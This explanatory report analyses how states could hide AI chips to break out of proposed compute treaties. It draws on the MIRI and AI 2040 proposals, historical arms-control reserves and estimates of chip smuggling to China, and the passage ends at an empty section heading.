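# Hidden AI chip stockpiles and rapid breakout from a compute treaty

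## Compute treaties, hidden chips and what breakout means

A compute treaty is an international agreement that limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting or monitoring the chips and computation used for it. Researchers have drafted such agreements, but no government has signed one. Under the drafts, each state would report its AI chips for an inventory, and inspectors would check where those chips are and what they do. A state that wanted to cheat could leave some chips off the inventory and keep them in storage, switched off, while the treaty held. The hidden stockpile would become useful when the treaty collapsed or the state withdrew, because the state could then immediately start training a powerful model. Arms-control specialists call such a rapid move a breakout.

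### Why treaties would count chips

An AI model consists largely of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have trillions of them. In a training run, a cluster of computers feeds data through the model and adjusts the parameters in small steps until the output improves. Developers usually begin with pre-training on a very large body of general data and go on to post-training, which fits the model to particular tasks. Inference is the use of the finished model. A treaty that forbade large training runs could still let people use the models they already have, but the hardware does not separate the two activities. Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that argues for an international halt to the most advanced AI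 development.)

Ideally, a treaty would limit what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, who drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prefer that too, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. The amount of computation used in training is a rough substitute, since the most capable models have tended to come from the largest training runs.

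Computation is also easier to inspect than code or data, which anyone with access can copy in minutes. AI chips are expensive physical objects, and a frontier model takes thousands of them. Few firms can make these chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines the process requires. Scher and colleagues acknowledge one significant exception, China's emerging domestic supply chain.

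The approach's weak point is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could do what once took more than 400, and inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters. A hidden stockpile could therefore become more dangerous while in storage, if its owner kept up with the research.

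### Measuring a training run

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of FLOP, or floating-point operations: single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. One H100e is 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and roughly twice that if the chip works with coarser 8-bit numbers. No real run reaches the peak speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The share that a run does achieve is its utilisation. Together these give the length of a run:

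training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Scher and colleagues calculate training times for 16 H100s at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, which they regard as realistic but optimistic. A 10^22 FLOP run takes about a week, and a 10^24 FLOP run takes two years. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100e would finish the larger run in about 28 hours. A limit on total FLOP is therefore of little use without a limit on how many unmonitored chips anyone can bring together.

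### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 contains both limits. It aims to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections.

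No party could conduct or permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Further training of models that existed when the treaty began would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The drafters deliberately set the limit below the amount of computation used to train the leading models of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then near the state of the art, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and 50 to 100 existing models had already exceeded the limit. A separate article would restrict research to keep better algorithms from undermining the limit on computation.

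The hardware rules bear more directly on hidden chips. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing power, whether in one building or linked by a fast network, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. States would have 120 days to find and gather these clusters. They would also submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Broken or surplus chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction, which would make it harder for a state to write off chips and secretly keep them.

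The threshold of 16 is a compromise. It exempts nearly all private owners and makes a forbidden run on unmonitored hardware very slow, but Scher and colleagues expect it to be hard to enforce because small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. Owners could keep sets below the threshold outside the declared sites as long as nobody pooled them.

Inspectors would track new chips from the fabrication of their memory and logic to their installation in a declared facility, and any plant where they could not do this would have to stop production. The Executive Council could also cap annual output to prevent a build-up that would "reduce the time required for a Party to develop ASI [artificial superintelligence] after withdrawal". That clause deals with declared chips, which a state can legally accumulate beyond its needs to prepare for the end of a treaty.

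Scher and colleagues concede that because their treaty would leave AI chips in existence, a state that decided to flout it might move fast enough to leave others little time to respond. They suggest that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments instead dismantled the chips and the supply chain. Their design keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on verification and the political will to enforce the rules. Part of their answer to breakout is to consolidate the chips in known places, where they are easier to watch and easier to disable if a state breaks the treaty. A hidden stockpile would weaken that protection because other governments could not disable chips they had not found.

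### AI 2040: Plan A

The second proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is written as a story. Published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, it describes year by year how governments might handle advanced AI well. They recommend this "Plan A" but do not expect governments to carry it out, although they do mean the consequences they describe as predictions. In the scenario, the US and China strike a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would arrive in 2030, according to the project's announcement of *AI 2040*.

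The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, describes its terms for chips in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records and other evidence, and move them into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", that the other side may audit. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander estimates it will take one to two years to develop.

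So far this plan resembles the MIRI draft, but the two differ on what the monitored chips may be used for. An unofficial digest, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, describes a temporary halt to new training, after which training resumes under "Total Research Transparency". Companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but the model weights (the trained parameters) stay closed, partly because a covert project could exploit them. Both countries then raise a ceiling on capabilities at the same rate, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most capable humans.

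The MIRI draft separates legal from illegal training with a fixed number, while Plan A has a moving ceiling and leaves its rules on training practices to negotiation. One critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that this makes the deal only a transparency mechanism through which the stronger parties impose their preferences. When the limits on training keep shifting, the clearest breach is owning a large number of chips that the other side does not know about.

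Plan A allows for hidden chips. It estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of the existing stock, and it treats the missing 1.5 percent as a possible secret training project. In Alexander's account, such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which is one reason Plan A doesn't let the deal run indefinitely.

Neither proposal is current policy, and no compute treaty is in force as of early December 2026. The US and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent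 said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### What a state could do with undeclared chips

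A state that signs one of these agreements but keeps some chips back could use them for covert training, running a forbidden project in secret while the treaty is in force. The project would produce models and practical experience month by month, but it would also draw electricity, give off heat and need staff who might talk.

Alternatively, the state could leave the chips in storage, which would give inspectors much less to notice but forgo years of possible work. It could also change course later. It might train in secret for a few years, then shut the project down when inspections tightened and keep the hardware for later. Or it might store the chips at first and switch them on once it thought the treaty was failing. The chips are the same in every case, so an inspector who found a warehouse full of them could not tell from the hardware alone what the owner had planned.

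Storing chips helps a state only if it later attempts breakout. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" to mean a party's attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. A somewhat broader definition is more useful for stockpiles, in which breakout is an open or quickly detected dash for the forbidden capability after a state has left the treaty or the treaty has collapsed. Breakout time is the time from the decision to make that dash until the capability exists. For AI, a natural end point is the completion of a frontier run, which is a training run that produces a model at least as capable as the best available when the treaty ends.

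Stored chips cannot start such a run on the day of the decision. Engineers first have to install them, supply power and cooling, connect them with a fast network, and test the whole. Activation time is the time this takes. If training starts only when the cluster is complete, then

breakout time = activation time + training time

The second term may be quite short. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI limit, would take just under four months on 10,000 H100e and 12 days on 100,000. With a large stockpile, most of the breakout time could therefore be activation time, and the outcome would depend more on electricians and network engineers than on chip speed.

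The time a hidden stockpile saves is the difference between a state's breakout time with the hidden chips and its breakout time without them. A short breakout time alone does not show that the stockpile was worth hiding, because a state that leaves a treaty may still have its declared chips and can try to buy or make more. If a state had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips and kept control of the other 98.5 percent, a training run on all of them would be only 1.5 percent shorter than one on the declared chips alone. If its rivals had disabled the declared chips, or if the treaty provided for their destruction when the deal ended, as Plan A does, the hidden chips might be all the state had.

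A state thinking of cheating, and the inspectors who would have to anticipate it, would need to ask how much time a hidden stockpile would save once the treaty ended. They would also need to ask whether that head start would be the main gain from cheating, or whether the chips would be worth more if used secretly while the treaty was still in force.

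## How states have kept reserves for the end of a treaty

No compute treaty is in force, so the closest evidence on hidden reserves comes from older arms treaties. Several states have kept back part of what a treaty limited, or kept the means to make more of it quickly. Iran accumulated enriched uranium and the machines to enrich it further. The United States and Russia put nuclear warheads in storage. Japan designed naval support ships that could become aircraft carriers, and the Soviet Union built biological weapons plants that would start full production only in a war. Some of these reserves were legal and some were not, and making them usable could take from days to years.

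### Nuclear hedging

Scholars have studied this behaviour most closely among states that could build nuclear weapons but have not. Ariel Levite, an Israeli specialist in nuclear policy, called it nuclear hedging in *Never Say Never Again* (2002). A hedging state keeps, or appears to keep, a realistic option to build nuclear weapons with its own technology within a few weeks to a few years. Levite's leading example was Japan, which has plutonium and an advanced nuclear industry.

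The political scientist Vipin Narang, in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), sorts hedgers by how deliberately they prepare. Some simply acquire useful technology through a civilian programme. Others shorten the path to a bomb in case a threat grows or an ally abandons them. "Hard" hedgers complete most of the steps toward a bomb but stop just short of building one. Narang puts "hiders" in a separate group because they try to finish a weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is built.

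In these terms, covert training is hiding, while a hidden chip stockpile is a hedge kept secret. An ordinary hedge is useful partly because other governments know about it, which may deter them or make them more willing to negotiate. But a state cannot bargain with hidden chips without revealing them.

### Iran and the calculation of breakout time

The idea of breakout time owes much of its prominence to the dispute over Iran's uranium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb. Centrifuges, which are fast-spinning machines, raise that share. Power reactors typically need 3 to 5 percent and weapons about 90 percent. Analysts measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), and the basic calculation has the same form as the one for a training run, with the work to be done divided by the capacity to do it:

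breakout time = enrichment work still needed for one bomb ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

In 2015, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimated for the Washington Institute how quickly Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Starting from natural uranium, this takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU), a measure of enrichment effort. Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its oldest model, each capable of up to 1 SWU a year, so it would need six to seven months. If it started instead from its stock of 3.5 percent enriched uranium, it would need three months.

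The stock of enriched uranium matters so much because the early stages of enrichment take most of the work. Enriching uranium to 20 percent is about 90 percent of the work of reaching weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas at 20 percent and was running more than 10,000 centrifuges. Analysts put its breakout time at two to three months.

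US negotiators had instructions to extend Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The final deal, which Iran reached with six world powers in 2015, allowed only 5,060 centrifuges to enrich uranium for ten years and capped the stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for fifteen, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. That stock was too small to make a bomb. By Heinonen's figures, 5,060 centrifuges would provide roughly 5,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, enough to make one bomb from natural uranium.

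The one-year figure was a rough estimate. Analysts knew the old centrifuges well from years of inspection reports, but had to guess how well newer models worked, how many machines would break and how quickly Iran could rearrange them. The figure also covered only the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb. Turning the material into metal, building the device and fitting it to a missile would take more time. An Israeli assessment in 2020 reportedly estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years to build a weapon. Breakout time also doesn't show whether a state intends to build a bomb. Iran's breakout time had fallen to between three and six months by mid-2020, but the US State Department found no sign that Iran had decided to build one.

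All these figures assume that Iran would use its known sites. US intelligence agencies thought it more likely to use secret ones, which specialists call "sneak-out". A state that relies on secret sites alone has fewer machines and less material, so it needs much more time, but it may have that time if nobody notices. Iran had already built two enrichment plants without declaring them. An exiled opposition group exposed the one at Natanz in 2002, and the American, British and French leaders revealed the one at Fordow in 2009. The 2015 deal therefore gave inspectors the right to timely access to undeclared sites as well as declared ones.

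The owner of a hidden chip stockpile would acquire the chips in secret, as in a sneak-out, but use them only for a breakout.

The United States left the deal in 2018. From May 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, notifying the IAEA as it went. It has stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 percent since April 2021 and has installed faster centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. On 12 June 2025 it declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but a 12-day Israeli and American bombing campaign began that morning, and Iran has not let them return to any of the bombed sites. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

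The agency also cannot establish how much uranium there is now or where it is, and its estimate of 440.9 kilograms dates from the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60 percent enrichment, that amount would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs, assuming 25 kilograms per bomb.

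Iran had declared this uranium, and the IAEA lost track of it only when inspections stopped. The same could happen to declared chips. A treaty's register would show where they were at the last update, but the owner could start moving them as soon as the inspectors left.

### American and Russian warheads in storage

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could deploy 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, so keeping a reserve was legal. Both countries had met the limits partly by taking warheads off missiles that could carry more, and each knew that the other could put them back, which is called uploading. US officials have long openly described their stored warheads as a hedge.

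The negotiators did try to restrict how fast either side could use it. Each country could have no more than 800 launchers in total, including those not deployed, so that neither could keep a large number of spare missiles and bombers ready for its spare warheads. Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates what the United States could still do:

| Where the warheads would go | Possible US increase | Time needed |
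|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Days or weeks for the hundreds already stored at bomber bases |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 realistically, 800 to 900 in theory | Many months, because each submarine has to return to port |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Several years to refill 50 empty silos; no figure for the rest |

Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, another 200 to 300 to its submarines, and hundreds of weapons to its bombers. If Russia and the United States both loaded as many weapons as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists considers that highly unlikely, partly because a submarine whose missiles all carry the maximum number of warheads gives commanders fewer options, and nuclear weapons on bombers are more exposed to accidents and terrorist attacks.

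New START's verification had broken down before the treaty ended. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped exchanging data, and the United States followed with similar measures. The State Department later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiating team, urged senators to support the extra year. TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* reports her warning that Russia could otherwise begin "a rapid upload campaign" while the United States was still preparing its response to China's nuclear build-up.

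New START expired on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's senior arms control official, said the United States still had "non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use if the president directed it to, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. At about the same time, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

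When those six months ended, the two governments were not holding arms control talks, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva blamed the lapse on American readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability". In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), also from Sputnik.

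When the treaty ended, each side already knew roughly how many warheads the other could upload. That capacity became more worrying because neither side had the inspections and data exchanges that would have shown whether the other had started uploading. Governments that feared hidden chips would have the same trouble detecting a breakout, and they would not know the size of the reserve either.

### Japanese ships built for conversion

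The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers that each major naval power could own. Japan was allowed 81,000 tons, and Britain and the United States 135,000 each. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed a loophole for small carriers. Naval support ships such as submarine tenders, which supply submarines at sea, were still exempt from the tonnage limits if they met restrictions on speed and armament.

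In the 1930s the Japanese navy ordered several support ships that its yards could later rebuild as light carriers. It launched the submarine tender *Taigei* in 1933 and then built two more ships, *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki*, for the same purpose. The navy built the ships openly but kept its plan for them secret until the conversions made it obvious. Much of what historians know about the original designs comes from Japanese records and officers' accounts that became available after the Second World War.

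Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. The navy finished converting the ships several years after that. *Takasaki* became the carrier *Zuiho* at the end of 1940, after about a year's work, and *Tsurugizaki* became *Shoho* about a year later. *Taigei* went into the yard in December 1941, and the navy expected the conversion to take about three months, but it took nearly a year. The yard had to replace the ship's troublesome diesel engines with steam turbines, and an American bomb hit the ship in dock in April 1942.

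The reserve gave Japan carriers sooner than building new hulls would have, although later than planned. Peacetime service had already exposed the problems with *Taigei*'s engines, whereas chips that had never run together as a cluster could have faults their owner had not yet discovered.

### Soviet plants on standby

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has never had an inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, mostly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with about 40 research and production sites. The programme included reserve production facilities, which Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, described to the US Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998). These "mobilization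 capacities" did other work in peacetime but could rapidly switch to weapons production if war was imminent. The programme tested them to check that they were ready.

The best-documented reserve is the plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes it as one of six mothballed plants that the Soviet state kept for total war. Construction began in 1982 behind a civilian biotechnology factory, which supplied the plant's heat and electricity and served as its cover. Western experts estimated that the plant, which never ran at full capacity, could have produced 300 metric tons of weapons-grade anthrax in ten months once mobilised.

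The production lines stood largely idle, but the site's staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991. They developed weapons agents and production methods, as well as some civilian products. The standby capacity therefore depended on an active, illegal research programme, and it did not last long after the Soviet collapse, when Moscow stopped paying and many of the specialists left. The United States later paid to dismantle the plant, and its Defense Department took down the main production building in 2006, according to NTI's *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"*.

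Western governments had suspected a secret programme since 1979, when an anthrax leak from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed some 70 people, but they did not know how big it was. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American and British inspections of Soviet sites in 1991 exposed less. Alibek, then a senior official, later testified that the Soviets had covered up the evidence as best they could.

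President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russian officials have since resumed denying it. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), most public knowledge of the program comes from former Biopreparat staff, and the official documents remain classified. Defectors' accounts can be hard to check, but the Americans who helped dismantle the Stepnogorsk plant saw the buildings themselves. The military's institutes have stayed closed to outsiders, so even this famous case is only partly known.

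### How far the comparison with chips holds

A stock of enriched uranium shortens breakout because some of the enrichment work is already done. Stored chips are more like spare centrifuges, since they add capacity but leave all the training to be done after a state decides to break out. The closest equivalent to enriched uranium would be a partly trained model, which a state could obtain only by training in secret or by keeping one from before the treaty.

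A state could also hide uranium for decades and lose almost none of it, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Chips age, and even those that still work fall behind newer models. In this way they resemble the Stepnogorsk plant, which needed money and skilled people to remain useful.

Nuclear analysts can calculate breakout time because they know roughly how much material a bomb requires. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a model that gives its owner a decisive advantage, or whether any amount would be enough. Any estimate would also go out of date as algorithms improved. An analyst can estimate how long a hidden stockpile would take to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but not whether the resulting model would justify breaking a treaty. Estimates of Iran's breakout time have a milder form of this problem, since they cover the time needed to produce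 the material for a bomb but not the time needed to build one.

The lesson most applicable to chips is that a state can use a reserve quickly only if everything else the reserve needs is already in place. The United States could load bombers within days because the aircraft and many of the weapons are at the same bases, whereas refilling empty silos would take years. Stored chips would likewise be quick to use only if a suitable building were ready.

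The strategic stakes may differ too. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear treaties rest on both sides accepting rough parity and mutual vulnerability. Even with a few hundred extra warheads on one side, each country could still destroy the other. In AI, a head start of even a few months might matter a great deal if it could grow into a lasting monopoly, but a hidden stockpile would matter much less if rivals could always catch up. The historical cases cannot settle whether rivals in AI could catch up.

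These cases also differ in how much they show about detection. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that people who apply nuclear history to AI often mix up two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear material inside a country does not go into weapons. Under arms control treaties, rival states check each other's compliance with agreed limits. New START is the second kind and did not require anyone to find stored warheads, so it offers little evidence about the chances of finding stored chips. Iran's undeclared plants are a better comparison.

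In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version, or in the comparable systems for arms limits and nuclear tests, but these systems had faced only a few known attempts at serious violations.

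This record and the four cases include only reserves that someone declared or discovered. Some came to light because Japan lost a war, the Soviet Union broke up, or scientists and exiles talked. A state that hid a reserve successfully and later scrapped it would not appear, and nobody has counted the states that could have hidden one but chose not to. It is therefore impossible to estimate from these cases how often treaty members keep secret reserves, or what share of those reserves are discovered.

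One case is still enough to show that large-scale concealment is possible. The Soviet Union hid the scale of a banned programme from Western intelligence for some 17 years after signing the convention, while tens of thousands of people worked on it. But the convention had no inspectors, and a state hiding chips would face them under either of the current proposals.

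## How many chips a state could hide

The Soviet Union could build its standby plants with its own engineers and materials, but a state that wants a secret reserve of AI chips may have to get many of them from abroad, because so few firms make good ones. The size of the reserve would depend on how many chips the state could divert from foreign trade or its own industry without leaving records that inspectors could follow later.

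Nearly all the evidence concerns China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied them anyway. The best estimate is that they had delivered computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's median forecast is that a deliberate Chinese effort could divert the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s in the year before a treaty. That would be a smaller share of the world's stock than the smuggled chips were, because the stock would be about ten times larger by then.

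### What smugglers have already moved

Allen told a US House committee in his *Written Testimony* that he had found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when Washington tightened the export controls. Industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. In mid-2024, journalists interviewed members of eight separate smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

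The most detailed estimate of the total comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and computation behind AI. It gives a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

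The researchers made two estimates of chip smuggling to China, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers in China. For the first, they added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. They reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for unreported cases. Their central assumption is that a quarter of all diversion had been reported, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

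The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, with most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also adds an allowance for chips that buyers import themselves without going through a dealer. The median is 700,000 H100e. The final estimate combines the two, with more weight on the one based on diversion cases because indictments often give specific quantities.

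The blend looks more precise than the evidence behind it. Averaging two uncertain estimates narrows the range, but these two are not fully independent, since some of the same cases appear in both. The list of known cases is also very uneven. Two alleged schemes account for nearly nine-tenths of its computing power:

- US prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, over $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware that went to a front company. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million of it reached China.
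- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, traced corporate records that connect the company to past Chinese state investment.

One more discovery of that size, or the collapse of one of these cases, would change the total considerably.

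### Chip counts and computing power

An earlier estimate seems much lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist relied mainly on press investigations, and they also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although Grunewald and Fist consider these data unreliable.

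Much of the gap between 140,000 and 660,000 arises because the lower figure, from CNAS, is for physical chips over one year, while the higher one is for H100 equivalents (H100e) over two years. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips, which is close to the CNAS figure.

The conversion makes a large difference because chips vary so much in speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of the H100. Its figures imply the following rates:

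| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, a slower model designed for legal sale in China | 0.15 | 670,000 |
| Nvidia A100, released in 2020 | 0.32 | 320,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 130,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia B200, shipped in large numbers from 2025 | 2.5 | 40,000 |

The number of physical chips determines how much the owner has to move and store, and how many serial numbers inspectors have to trace. H100e give a better idea of how quickly the chips could train a model, but they are a rough guide because they leave out memory and software. For example, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for running finished models, according to ChinaTalk, even though it looks weak in the table.

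Estimates of total computing power can differ even when they start from nearly the same number of chips. ChinaTalk counted the CNAS paper's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, assuming that smugglers mostly chose H100s and the equally fast H200s. Epoch AI converted nearly the same number of chips to 103,000 H100e, because the CNAS model assumed that about a third were older A100s.

ChinaTalk then added 312,000 H100e for 2025, which brings its two-year total to 452,000 H100e, or about 378,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 chips. The two estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips because Epoch's researchers think that B200s and similar models made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

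The three estimates agree reasonably well, but they share much of their method. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch's researchers borrowed the CNAS approach to counting dealers. All three depend on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Supermicro case broke.

### What the smuggling record leaves out

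Records of individual shipments account for a tiny part of these totals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy about 540 H100s at $25,000 each, a price that two of the cases in Epoch's list imply.

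The same investigation found 56 restricted chips in the contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that buyers often included such chips in large orders for many products, which makes them harder for US regulators to notice. The two finds total about 600 chips, or about 0.1% of the 466,000 in Epoch's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the documents named. Its work confirms particular routes and buyers but cannot establish the total.

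None of these figures measures a stockpile. Most of the known buyers seem to have wanted the chips for immediate use. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese electrical appliance company, so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Chips lose value as newer models appear, so buyers have little reason to store them unused. The Chinese government could turn these chips into a hidden reserve only by taking working hardware from many owners and persuading everyone involved to keep quiet.

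The smugglers also faced weaker enforcement than a treaty should provide. The US agency that enforces the export controls had six officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist, and Chinese law reportedly limited its investigations inside China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so dealers could advertise. Under a compute treaty, the Chinese government would have promised to declare the same chips, and foreign inspectors would have a right to look for them.

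In other respects, the smuggling figures could understate what a state might hide, because a government does not need to smuggle chips that it can buy legally or make at home. ChinaTalk estimates that China had bought about 460,000 H100e legally from foreign firms and obtained another 904,000 from Chinese ones, together about three times its estimate of the smuggled total. Any of these could go into storage before a treaty required their owner to declare them. But the largest part of ChinaTalk's total, about a million H100e, is chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Beijing could not hide those, and the host governments could cut off access to them.

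A government could also be harder to observe than a dealer. Journalists learned about the Chinese market partly because sellers were looking for customers, but a state stocking its own warehouse would not need to advertise. Ilie (2026), in *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, relays a report that China's spy agency has been running a secret campaign to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. That campaign is meant to supply companies that want to develop AI, so it is not evidence of a state reserve.

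### A forecast for a treaty in 2029

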